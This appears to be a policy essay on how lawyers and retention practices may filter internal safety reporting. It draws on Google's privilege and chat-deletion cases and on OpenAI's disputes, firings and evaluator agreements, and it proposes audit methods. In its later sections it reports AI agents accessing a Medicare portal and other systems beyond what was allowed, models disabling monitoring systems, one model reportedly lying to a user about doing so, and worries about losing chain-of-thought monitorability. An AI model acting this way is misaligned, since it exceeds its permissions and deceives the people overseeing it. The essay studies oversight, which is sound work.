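The Justice Department's *Memorandum in Support of the United States' Motion for Sanctions Against Google* (2023) reproduces one training exercise that was about a failing product and had nothing to do with competition. Employees had to imagine that they and a colleague called Echo were still at work at 11 p.m. on a new product, the gStroller, and that part of it had just crashed for the 14th time. Echo had drafted an email to the team lead titled "This Thing Will Never Work". The employee could advise Echo to send it, send it in the morning, talk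 to the team lead in the morning, or chat "off the record" instead.

Google described the last option as "Better than sending the email, but not without risk", because anyone in the chat could copy it into a document. The department quoted only the first half of that sentence in the opening of its motion. Although few managers would object to advising a tired engineer not to send an angry email, Echo's email also reports that a product keeps failing. That makes it much like an internal flag, and Google compared the options partly by whether the company would keep a record.

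### How employees used the advice

In July 2019 a Google product manager emailed two supervisors about a deal with the phone maker LG and wrote at the top, "Kate – please advise as needed." Kate Lee, an in-house lawyer, never replied. In another thread a director asked whether someone could add a lawyer and "make it ACP" (attorney-client privileged). When an employee forgot to include a lawyer, a colleague pointed out that the thread needed one "to be actually privileged".

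Senior executives did the same. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, emailed a colleague about an upcoming news story, marked the email privileged and added a note to Walker, "Kent pls advice". Pichai later admitted that he had marked some emails as privileged to show that they were confidential, not because he wanted legal advice.

The Justice Department searched Google's documents for phrases such as "please advise" near the first names of five of its lawyers, and found 9,329 documents. Some of these probably contained genuine requests for legal advice, so the figure doesn't measure misuse. Still, Google gave up privilege on tens of thousands of documents after the department challenged its claims, so the false labels delayed Google's opponents more than they protected its emails.

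### How the chats disappeared

Google normally kept messages in its chat program for between 30 days and 18 months if a setting called "history" was on, and deleted them after 24 hours if it was off. History was off by default in one-on-one chats and most others, but always on in named rooms with threaded discussions. An employee who turned it on in the middle of a conversation saved only the messages that followed.

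The Justice Department argued that Google had to stop deleting records relevant to the search case by May 2019, when Google began withholding documents as privileged because of the coming investigation. In November 2019 Google told the department that a legal hold "suspends auto-deletion". But the hold didn't cover chats with history off. Google left it to employees to turn history on whenever they discussed a relevant topic.

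Hardly any employees seem to have turned chat history on. Two executives testified that they had kept it off throughout their time at the company. In a separate advertising lawsuit by Texas and other states, the plaintiffs' expert examined a log of 21,269 messages and found that Google had lost at least 18,566 of them, or 87 percent. None of the employees in the log had turned history on. The expert worked for the plaintiffs, and the log covered a limited period, but the findings are consistent with the executives' testimony.

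Employees' messages suggest that many understood the chat history setting well. 404 Media quotes one who wrote "pls turn off history" and another who complained, "ugh pl stop this chat, for some reason History is on." When one employee wanted to keep a record as a memory aid, a colleague refused, saying the discussion touched on legal matters and saved messages were "discoverable".

Some staff also said they spoke more openly when history was off. In a chat quoted in the Justice Department's *United States' Reply in Support of Its Motion for Sanctions Against Google* (2023), an employee wanted history off "so that we can speak (more) freely". Deleting messages can therefore help two people speak candidly, but it also keeps their colleagues from learning what they said. Some Google employees complained that they had lost important conversations because history was off by default.

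Google agreed in February 2023 to save the chats of employees under a legal hold, just before the Justice Department filed its motion over deleted chats. The New York Times reported in November 2024 that Google had since made saving chats the general default, and that some employees had reacted by forming a WhatsApp group.

### Google's defense

Google called Communicate with Care "legitimate guidance" on how to write to in-house lawyers, according to Sidley's *DOJ Accuses Google of Intentionally Misusing Privilege to Hide Sensitive Documents* (2022). In a filing described in Competition Policy International's *Google Wants Sanctions Request Denied in Their Antitrust Suit*, Google said the accusations were "baseless" and rested on a misreading of a few slides. Large companies need to teach employees when to ask for legal advice. Google's problem was that its slides and its employees' emails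 often did not address whether anyone wanted legal advice.

Google's defense of deleting chats was stronger in principle. In an internal memo, it compared a short-lived chat to a phone call or an in-person conversation, which companies don't normally record. The U.S. Supreme Court remarked in 2005, in a case about the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, that companies commonly adopt retention policies partly to keep information from others, including the government. A company can generally delete old chats lawfully if it doesn't expect a lawsuit and no other rule requires it to keep them.

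Google also argued that chats with history off were less likely to be substantive, that it had told employees to save the relevant ones, and that the government had complained too late. It pointed out that it had disclosed parts of its policy in other investigations and that Google Chat's public help pages described the setting. The Justice Department replied that none of this had revealed what Google's own employees did by default, or that their chats disappeared every day despite the hold.

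### Judge Donato and the Play Store

Under the federal rule on lost electronic evidence, a judge can order measures to repair the harm if a party lost evidence through carelessness. If the party meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence, the judge can tell the jury that it may or must presume the evidence was unfavorable to that party.

Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, sued Google in August 2020 over its control of the Play Store, the main app store for Android phones. In January 2023 Judge James Donato held a hearing about Google's deleted chats. Google's head of information governance testified that the company could have turned chat history on for everyone under a legal hold but had chosen not to. Nobody at Google had checked whether employees were saving what they should.

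Donato found in March 2023 that Google had intended to keep the chats from being used in litigation. He ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' legal costs for the dispute, and waited for more evidence before deciding on anything further. That December he told the jurors they could, but did not have to, infer that the deleted messages would have been unfavorable to Google. He called this instruction a "reasonable and proportionate remedy".

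The jury found for Epic but didn't explain its verdict, so nobody can tell how much the instruction mattered. A federal appeals court upheld the verdict in July 2025. Google's appeal was mainly about the definition of the market, the conduct of the trial and the court's orders to change the Play Store, and it left Donato's findings about the chats in place.

### Judge Mehta and search

Judge Amit Mehta, who heard the Justice Department's search case in Washington, first had to deal with the emails on which a lawyer was copied but never replied. In April 2022 he called Google's labeling of these emails as privileged "eyebrow raising" but said he probably couldn't punish it (ABA Journal, *Google's 'privileged' email labeling, said to prevent lawsuit disclosure, was 'eyebrow raising'*), in part because he doubted his authority over conduct before the lawsuit (Reuters, *U.S. judge in Google case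 not convinced company's conduct will get sanction*, 2022). The next month he refused to impose sanctions but ordered Google to review all of those emails again (Bloomberg, *DOJ Loses Bid to Sanction Google for Withholding Documents*, 2022).

When Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had an illegal monopoly in search, he wrote that he was "taken aback" by how far the company went to avoid leaving a paper trail. He thought this might explain why the case contained few incriminating messages like those in the government's earlier case against Microsoft. He wrote that Google had trained its employees "rather effectively, not to create 'bad' evidence".

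The judge still imposed no sanction for the lost chats, because the sanctions the government wanted would not have changed his conclusion that Google was liable. He warned that Google might "not be so lucky" next time. He issued his decision on remedies, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), in September 2025, and Google appealed in January 2026.

### Judge Brinkema and advertising

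At a hearing in Virginia in August 2024, Judge Leonie Brinkema called Walker's 2008 memo an "incredible smoking gun" and Google's use of privilege "absolutely inappropriate and improper". She was also concerned that Google deleted chats by default. If Google had saved them by default, she said, the government could have seen when an employee deleted one and asked why. Because the system deleted nearly everything, the government could not tell why any particular chat was gone.

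In April 2025 Brinkema held that Google had illegally monopolized two markets for advertising technology. She wrote that Google's disregard of the rules on evidence and its misuse of privilege "may well be sanctionable". But the surviving documents were enough to prove the case, so like Mehta, she imposed no sanctions. Google said it would appeal the parts of the ruling it had lost.

All three judges criticized Google severely, but only Donato penalized it for the lost chats. A lawyer at another company would be taking a risk by concluding that deleting messages has few consequences, because Mehta and Brinkema declined to penalize Google for the deletions only after finding it liable on other evidence. In a closer case, a company might lose because the court presumes that its deleted chats contained damaging evidence.

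### How far this applies to safety findings

Google's experience supports two steps of the filtering argument, that lawyers want to control what staff write and that staff notice this. Walker changed a company-wide default with one announcement, and years later employees were correcting one another when someone forgot to copy a lawyer or left chat history on. An AI developer could get a similar result without threatening anyone.

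The evidence is much weaker on how many employees changed what they wrote. The plaintiffs had millions of documents to choose from, so 22 chats about turning off history don't show how common such requests were. The deletion figures show what happens when a company turns chat history off by default, but an employee who never changed the setting may not have thought about lawsuits at all. Many employees also kept writing frankly enough in email for two judges to find Google liable from the surviving documents.

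Google's practices also had a different cause, since they were a response to antitrust investigations and lawsuits rather than to a duty to report incidents. None of the three judges found that Google had lost information about the safety of a product. It isn't publicly known whether Google gave the training to people who test its AI models.

An engineer can usually leave "market share" out of a technical report without making it less useful. In the invented case of the model that stopped a monitoring script, the risky words would be "it looks deliberate", which is the red-teamer's main finding. If AI developers taught staff to avoid such words, engineers would lose more useful information than they did at Google.

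Short-lived chats could matter more under the reporting laws than careful wording. Suppose the red-teamer had first written to one colleague in a private chat that was deleted after 24 hours, and filed her ticket a week later. Even if nobody intended it, the company's records would suggest that it learned of the failure a week later than it did. If the failure was reportable, that week could decide whether the company met California's 15-day deadline or New York's 72-hour deadline.

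A developer that has just had a serious incident can seldom lawfully keep deleting chats by default, since it will usually have reason to expect a lawsuit or an investigation. In January 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which is now examining AI developers, added disappearing messages to their standard instructions on preserving evidence. Records are more vulnerable before anyone recognizes that an incident has happened, because an ordinary retention policy may delete early warnings.

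### Privilege and deletion at AI developers

OpenAI has had its own dispute over lawyers in chat channels. Authors suing the company for copyright infringement in New York want to know why it deleted two collections of books that came largely from Library Genesis, a website that offers pirated copies. OpenAI said it deleted them in 2022 because it no longer used them. It later withdrew that reason, then claimed that all its reasons were privileged.

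In November 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over internal messages about the deletion. She had read them privately and found that most of the messages in one Slack channel were not requests for legal advice. A company lawyer had written there only once, to suggest changing the channel's name from "excise-libgen" to "project-clear". She also held that OpenAI could not give a reason for the deletion and then use privilege to block questions about it.

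OpenAI disagreed with Wang's order and said it would appeal to the district judge, who can overturn it. The order is therefore better evidence of what the messages contained than of how far privilege extends. The new channel name revealed less than the old one, but Wang did not establish why the lawyer suggested it. If the lawyer wanted to limit OpenAI's legal exposure, the suggestion would count as legal filtering, though of a label rather than a safety finding.

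Wang had already dealt with deletion at OpenAI in May 2025, when she ordered the company to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. That requirement ended in September 2025. The order shows that a court can suspend an AI developer's normal deletion schedule during a lawsuit, though it has little to do with employees' candor because it covered customers' conversations.

The dispute closest to safety reporting is the District of Columbia's lawsuit against Meta over harm to young users, which concerns the company's social media apps and not its AI models. In October 2025 Judge Yvonne Williams ruled that Meta could not withhold some communications in which its lawyers had advised researchers to "block" or "button up" parts of their work on teenagers' mental health. She applied the crime-fraud exception, which removes privilege from communications that further a crime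 or fraud and requires much less proof than a verdict. Meta said the discussions were routine and that nobody had deleted or destroyed any research findings.

If Williams read the documents correctly, lawyers at a company that also develops AI tried to limit what researchers recorded about harm from its products. That is much closer to editing a red-team report than anything in the Google cases. As in those cases, the lawyers were worried about liability, by her account, and no incident reporting law was involved.

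## How safety concerns have been handled inside AI labs

In the Google and Meta cases, judges could make the companies hand over internal messages. The evidence about safety concerns at AI labs is thinner. Most of it comes from former employees in disputes with the labs, journalists with unnamed sources, or evaluators who accepted limits on what they could publish. Most of it also concerns OpenAI, because reporters watch the company closely and its agents caused the incidents that made several of these disputes public. OpenAI isn't necessarily worse than its rivals at handling concerns.

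### Exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that barred them from ever criticizing the company and from revealing that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly, refused to sign, expecting to lose most of his family's wealth.

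After Vox published the terms, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman apologized and said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. OpenAI dropped the clause from its standard exit paperwork, released most former employees from it, and published its Raising Concerns Policy later that year. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements had required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities.

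These terms are not evidence of legal filtering, although lawyers presumably drafted them. They restricted what criticism people could share with outsiders, not what staff wrote to one another. They also can't have been a response to incident reporting laws, because California passed SB 53 more than a year later. Staff still had to keep company information confidential after the clause was gone, and that obligation caused more trouble in 2026.

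### Referring ChatGPT users to the police

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI staff from investigations, operations, product policy and legal met to decide when the company should tell the police about a ChatGPT user. Mint, relaying another newspaper's investigation, reports that they reviewed about ten cases. OpenAI was referring roughly 15 to 30 users a year, and the investigators wanted to refer far more. The legal team argued for giving users more privacy, reportedly echoing Altman. The company said that referring too many people could also do harm, for example when police arrive unannounced at a young person's home.

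OpenAI contacted the police about a high-school student in Tennessee who seemed to be planning a shooting. It decided not to report a teenager in Texas who role-played an attack on his school for hours at a time, although he had uploaded a map of the building and a photo of himself with a gun. Employees don't know of any violence he has committed since.

Another user, Jesse Van Rootselaar, described gun violence over several days. Some employees read this as a sign of a real attack and wanted to alert the police, but OpenAI's leaders decided not to. In February 2026, Van Rootselaar allegedly killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Victims' families have filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI. Altman apologized for not alerting the police, and the company says it would report the same account to them today.

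The employees were worried about users rather than a model failure, but the Texas case involved both. ChatGPT reportedly advised the teenager on where to enter the building and what to say to the police, so a referral could have led officers to ask about the model's answers too. That would have given the company a self-interested reason to keep quiet, but the reported reasons, users' privacy and the harm that police visits can cause, are each plausible on their own.

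In this case, the lawyers influenced whether an authority heard about a concern. Mint doesn't report that they told anyone to reword assessments or stop writing them, and staff were able to argue their case in a meeting. So this looks like a disagreement over disclosure rather than legal filtering. SB 53 was not yet in force, and it covers a different kind of event.

The lawsuits could still affect what employees write, because an assessment that a user seems likely to kill someone is now evidence that OpenAI had a warning. The company could respond by referring more users, as it says it has, by discouraging staff from putting such assessments in writing, or by doing both.

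### The Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on September 10, between ten days and almost six weeks later.

Those dates don't show what happened in between. An engineer may have flagged the access at once and then waited for a lawyer, or the investigation may have taken weeks. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, OpenAI had been reviewing its agents' activities for months and notifying the organizations they had affected. By early October it had alerted more than 100 of them (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*). A long list of suspicious logs would explain some of the delay, even if no lawyer slowed the process.

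As in the Medicare case, OpenAI was late to disclose its agents' use of DseWiki, the German website for software developers. It did so only after outside researchers had discovered the activity. Nolan writes that the company had reportedly known for months. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary from people who support AI whistleblowers, puts the delay at weeks. Altman responded to criticism of the delays by saying, "We have not been as fast as we would have liked." OpenAI has conceded that it needs clearer standards for disclosing incidents.

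A lack of standards seems a better explanation than legal filtering, though it also gives lawyers plenty of room to wait. The Medicare case fits the argument that a deadline would help. If a 72-hour deadline like New York's had started on the day in August when OpenAI learned of the access, the company would have missed it by at least a week. But the access probably would not have met the American laws' definition of an incident.

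DseWiki is the case with the clearest link to a reporting duty, because OpenAI sent the European Commission a report about it. If OpenAI thought it had a duty to report, that duty led to more disclosure in this case. We can't tell from the case whether engineers wrote about the incident differently because it might be reported.

### The dismissal of Korbak, Balesni and Wang

OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang on October 1, 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. All three worked on safety and alignment (getting models to do what people intend). Korbak and Balesni had also helped investigate the Hugging Face intrusion.

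Balesni and Korbak had been pressing the company about monitorability. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, and reading these steps can sometimes reveal that a model is planning to misbehave. New designs might let models do more reasoning without writing it down.

The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* describes how this concern moved through the company. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that AI companies avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in a Slack channel with two dozen staff, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal, which he says he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He says he also gave Greenblatt a copy without company secrets, after OpenAI authorized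 him to discuss it with Greenblatt.

Korbak, OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, says he also warned colleagues that METR would not get enough access. Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property. OpenAI agreed to a limited inquiry.

Both men used ordinary working channels, as OpenAI's policy recommends, and senior people heard their concerns. In their later letter with Wang, they do not complain that lawyers edited or blocked anything.

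On September 1, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the article "confused", and within weeks the company was looking for the source of the leak. Security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The staff saw that some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. A week later, OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and fired them.

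#### OpenAI's account and theirs

Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a note that OpenAI's research leaders published on October 9. They wrote that the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described in their letter. They denied that the company had ever fired anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI told KJZZ that the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It has not said what information they mishandled.

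The researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their version of events in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to three of the company's safety oversight bodies. They deny being the source for The Information's article and point out that the article damaged their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits. Korbak writes that OpenAI was still working out its policies for outside investigators while he was dealing with METR, and that he tried to follow the rules in place at the time.

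OpenAI had given Wang access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says she asked the IT department to remove the access when she no longer needed it, but the department did not. In September she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. She says OpenAI told her it was firing her for repeatedly accessing the executive's email. But an OpenAI spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what Wang did wrong.

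The researchers went further in posts on X than in the letter. Korbak wrote that he believed OpenAI had fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents, as quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He also said OpenAI gave him its reasons only verbally and without details. Balesni wrote that he thought OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests, according to Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

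Some evidence suggests that OpenAI doesn't punish dissent in general. According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition to slow down frontier AI development. OpenAI evidently didn't fire them. Pachocki had also publicly shared the worry about monitorability. But the researchers have a narrower complaint, because they think OpenAI punished people who both raised concerns and worked closely with outsiders. OpenAI's public statements are too vague to refute this. None of the three researchers appears to have sued, so neither side has had to support its account under oath.

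On the public evidence, leak control explains the dismissals better than legal filtering does. OpenAI was looking for whoever had revealed a model design, and even by the researchers' account, the company objected to how they dealt with outsiders, not to how they worded internal flags. There is also no sign that a reporting duty played a part, since no incident reporting law requires a company to report a new design.

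Leak control can still suppress a safety concern without anyone intending it. The researchers thought the design OpenAI wanted to keep secret was dangerous, so they could hardly explain the danger to an outside expert without coming close to revealing the design. OpenAI had fired another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal.

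#### Disappearing messages

Korbak says he communicated with Greenblatt on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal. Balesni and Korbak say OpenAI's leaders cited disappearing messages as a reason for firing them. OpenAI says it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the firings. Korbak calls using disappearing messages a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley.

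Google set its chat system to delete employees' messages by default. At OpenAI, employees chose to delete messages themselves, and the company objected. It had a fair reason, since it couldn't check whether the deleted messages contained secrets, and the researchers couldn't use them to show that they didn't. A company under investigation may also have to preserve messages about an incident, but OpenAI has not publicly given that as its reason.

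The dismissals give staff a reason either to keep their work conversations on Slack or to have fewer of them. The company would have a fuller record of what staff said in the first case and less of one in the second.

#### Did the firings silence anyone?

The three researchers wrote that their dismissal had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". Korbak told The Wall Street Journal that colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. Wang worried that employees would be too frightened to tell auditors what was really happening, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

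These are secondhand reports from people with a grievance, and they don't show how many colleagues felt this way. The fear of talking to third parties is plausible, because OpenAI said the dismissals were about handling information. Staff who doubted this explanation would have more reason to fear raising concerns internally.

Even if OpenAI's leaders are telling the truth about why they fired the three, staff may still keep quiet because they don't believe the company's denial or can't tell what is allowed. The researchers made a modest request, asking OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organizations.

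Existing policies gave them little help with that question. OpenAI's policy covers concerns that staff raise internally, but the dispute was about conversations with people outside the company. The law may not help either. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, whom Nolan quotes, says California's protections don't extend to whistleblowers who go to private organizations or the press. The researchers might be protected if a court found that OpenAI had fired them for their internal warnings.

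Anonymous staff surveys before and after October 1 would be better evidence than either side's statements. Outside groups can survey enough people to be useful. METR surveyed 349 technical researchers, engineers and managers between February and April 2026, but it asked how they used AI tools at work, so the results don't show whether they felt free to object.

### What evaluators could see and publish

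The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR, but on November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, including METR. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

OpenAI and Anthropic had both let evaluators in before, on terms that varied a good deal:

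| Arrangement | What evaluators could see | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Four-company risk assessment, early 2026 | Internal models, their chains of thought and some nonpublic evidence | Companies approved which nonpublic evidence METR could disclose, but could not edit its report |
| OpenAI, test of GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | The model, its raw chain of thought and answers to a questionnaire | OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post |
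| OpenAI, review of agent monitoring, July and August 2026 | Code, documents and some technical staff | A broad summary only, which OpenAI could redact |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face investigation, August 2026 | Six days on the premises | OpenAI could redact, and METR disclosed whether the cuts mattered |
| Anthropic, embedded METR team, from October 2026 | Internal tools and systems, much as Anthropic's own risk teams see them | No prior approval, with redactions only in listed categories |

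The June arrangement, which required OpenAI's lawyers to approve a post that outsiders had written for the public, is the clearest documented case of lawyers at an AI lab controlling an account of a model's behavior. METR (2026) attributed the requirement to the sensitive information OpenAI had shared. The requirement doesn't show that the lawyers changed the post or that they review internal tickets in the same way.

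In the pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring system, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher for three weeks. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public received a summary. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. Lawyers in breach investigations often keep a full report from being written, but in this review the engineers who had to fix the flaws received one. Outsiders, however, can't judge how much the summary leaves out.

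METR has been able to tell readers more about the redactions in other reports. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on the Hugging Face intrusion, states that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions except where noted. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) makes a similar statement about all four companies. When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it found the redactions justified on balance. These statements are reassuring about the documents METR saw, but they can't cover what nobody wrote down or showed to METR.

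OpenAI has also published failures that no law clearly required it to report. According to The Hans India, it disclosed two cases in which its models disabled monitoring systems while carrying out tasks, and in one of them GPT-6 Astra reportedly lied to the user about doing so. That case resembles the hypothetical one in which a model stopped a monitoring script. SB 53's deception criterion covers models that deceive their developer, so lying to a user would not obviously make the case reportable. Lawyers would presumably have blocked a disclosure like this if they were filtering out everything that could embarrass the company.

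#### Anthropic's terms for METR

Anthropic has promised evaluators more than other labs have. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it says it aims to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish findings on risks, incidents and safety practices without Anthropic's approval.

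Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. This gives staff the kind of explicit permission that the dismissed OpenAI researchers asked for. However, they are not supposed to share certain categories of information, including model architectures, which Anthropic considers especially likely to leak. An Anthropic researcher who thought a new architecture was making a model harder to monitor might therefore face much the same problem as Balesni.

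Not every evaluator gets these terms. METR is so far the only one in the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

Anthropic links its new terms to its own September commitment and to the voluntary White House accord. OpenAI presents its November agreements as a way to meet its commitments under the same accord. Neither company's arrangements appear to come from a duty to report incidents.

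Anthropic can redact several kinds of material, and one of them, information protected by attorney-client privilege, matters directly for legal filtering. METR may explain publicly what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified. But sharing a privileged document with METR could weaken the privilege, so Anthropic's lawyers might prefer that METR never see it. In the monitor case, METR's staff could probably read the red-teamer's ticket, but they might not see the discussion of whether the model acted deliberately if counsel had moved it into a privileged thread.

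## How legal filtering could be detected

Suppose staff at a developer file 80 flags about models evading controls in 2026 and 40 in 2027. As with hospital reports, the totals alone don't show whether models failed less often, staff noticed fewer failures, or lawyers discouraged staff from putting them in writing.

English hospital regulators had the same difficulty when they judged each hospital's safety by the number of incidents its staff reported. In *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015) found no significant link between a hospital's reporting rate and its death rate or its patients' ratings of their care. They concluded that regulators shouldn't use reporting rates to assess safety.

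Detecting legal filtering therefore requires either information on what happened to each flag inside the company or a second record of failures that doesn't depend on staff.

### What happens to a ticket

The time between the first flag and the severity rating is the easiest thing to measure. It matters particularly in California, where Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* advises general counsel to define "discover" themselves. If a company decides that it discovers an incident only when someone rates its severity, each day before the rating postpones the deadline. If the wait then grew from two days to ten, but only for tickets about deceptive models, that would look like delay for legal reasons, although deception is hard to establish and may take longer to assess.

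The average wait for a rating can also understate delay if it leaves out tickets that are still unrated. If nine tickets get a rating within two days and a tenth is still waiting after three months, the average for rated tickets is two days at most, so an analyst has to count the open ticket too.

An auditor could also check how often severity ratings fall after legal review. For example, 20 of 50 tickets (40 percent) might end up with a lower rating after counsel reviews them, compared with 10 percent of the tickets that no lawyer sees. This gap could arise without filtering, because counsel gets the doubtful cases, whose ratings are the most likely to change. It would be more suspicious if legal review lowered 20 ratings and raised none, since a fair review should find some tickets that staff had underrated. Engineers from another team could also rate the same 50 tickets without knowing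 the outcome of the legal review. Neither check would detect a lawyer influencing the first rating by phoning the safety lead beforehand.

The most direct way to detect legal filtering is to compare a ticket's original wording with its final wording. Reviewers would read both versions in random order, alongside the log, and decide which describes the event more accurately. In the monitor case, they would choose "the model disabled the monitor" over "the monitor stopped during the task". A company might be able to justify one such edit, but it would struggle to explain a long series of edits that made tickets less accurate. The comparison can't detect anything the red-teamer chose to leave out of the original ticket.

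### Copied lawyers and unrecorded calls

An auditor could sample threads about model failures and calculate the share that include a lawyer but contain no legal question, much as the Justice Department did with Google's emails. However, this share may rise for a good reason once a 72-hour deadline applies, because staff then have to tell lawyers what happened even if they have nothing to ask. Staff can also lower it by adding "please advise" to every message, as some Google employees did. Checking whether the lawyer ever answered is therefore more informative.

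Calls are harder to examine. A calendar might show that a team spoke for 40 minutes after a flag, while the ticket shows that nobody wrote anything for the next week. But engineers often should use the phone when dealing with an urgent failure, so more calls don't by themselves suggest filtering. An auditor could measure the share of calls that led to a written account in the ticket within two days. If that share fell while the number of calls rose, the company would be recording less of what its engineers learned.

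### Near misses per reported incident

If staff report many near misses for each serious incident, they are probably reporting more than the events they can't hide. Howell and colleagues collected a decade of English hospital reports, in which 70.3 percent of incidents caused no harm and 0.9 percent caused severe harm or death, a ratio of about 78 to 1.

AI developers have too few reportable incidents for the ratio of near misses to reported incidents to be reliable. A lab with 200 near misses and one reported incident has a ratio of 200, and a second incident would cut it to 100 even if staff were just as candid. In a year without a reported incident, the ratio is undefined. Managers who know the ratio is monitored can also raise it by encouraging staff to file trivial near misses.

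### Asking staff

An anonymous survey can reach people who never wrote a ticket, and the EU Code of Practice lists such surveys among its examples of a healthy risk culture. Howell and colleagues found that hospitals had somewhat higher reporting rates if staff said their employer encouraged reporting, and lower rates if staff said it punished people involved in incidents. Both correlations were weak (0.26 and −0.18).

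Staff who don't fear punishment may still report little. In *Patient safety culture in a university hospital emergency department in Switzerland*, staff gave their department relatively good marks for not punishing errors, but its score for how often people reported them was among the lowest in an international comparison. American hospitals had the opposite pattern. The researchers lacked the data to test these differences statistically, but the results are still a reason to ask about behavior as well as fear when surveying staff at an AI lab. The survey could ask, for example, whether someone left a conclusion out of a ticket in the past three months because of legal concerns.

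Missing answers can greatly distort survey results in small teams. METR (2026) criticized Anthropic for counting one missing response as negative in a staff survey about how its models affected research, and recommended a bigger sample. Suppose six of a red team's eight members answer a survey on candor, and one says she has held something back. That is 17 percent of those who answered. If the other two didn't answer because they were afraid to, the real figure could be three in eight, or 38 percent.

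### Planted reports

A board could test the company's reporting system with a fake ticket. Someone the directors trust would describe a serious failure that never happened, record the correct severity in a sealed note, and see how colleagues rate, reword or reroute the ticket.

This would test what happens after someone writes a flag, but not whether red-teamers write flags. To test that, the board would have to plant a failure, such as a log in which a model disables a monitor, and see whether anyone reports it. Both tests could do harm. Staff who know that some tickets are fake may take real ones less seriously, and a lawyer who doesn't know about the test might start preparing a report to the state.

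Auditors can also use planted records to test their own methods. In *Recovering Hidden Wildlife–Vehicle Collisions from Existing Crash Data* (2026), researchers relabeled 25, 50 or 75 percent of confirmed animal collisions as other crashes, then compared their estimate of under-reporting with the gap they had created. An auditor could similarly mark some serious tickets as routine in a copy of a lab's database. If the audit missed most of them, its failure to find filtering in the real database would be only weak evidence that none had occurred.

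### Estimating the failures nobody flagged

Capture-recapture is a method for estimating how many events two incomplete records both missed. The Danish biologist Carl Georg Johannes Petersen used it in the 1890s to estimate the number of plaice in a fjord.

Suppose a lab's automated monitors log 120 events in a year in which a model evaded a control. Staff flag 80 such events, and 40 events appear in both records. The monitors therefore caught half of the events that staff flagged. If they also caught half of all events, the 120 they logged are half of the total:

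Estimated total = 120 × 80 / 40 = 240

Staff flagged 80 of these 240 events, or a third. The two records contain 160 different events between them, so an estimated 80 events appear in neither.

The table shows two things that could happen after a reporting law takes effect. Staff file 40 flags in both cases.

| | Monitors log | Staff flag | In both | Estimated total | Share that staff flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
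| Before the law | 120 | 80 | 40 | 240 | 33% |
| Afterward, if staff flag fewer of the failures | 120 | 40 | 20 | 240 | 17% |
| Afterward, if there are fewer failures | 60 | 40 | 20 | 120 | 33% |

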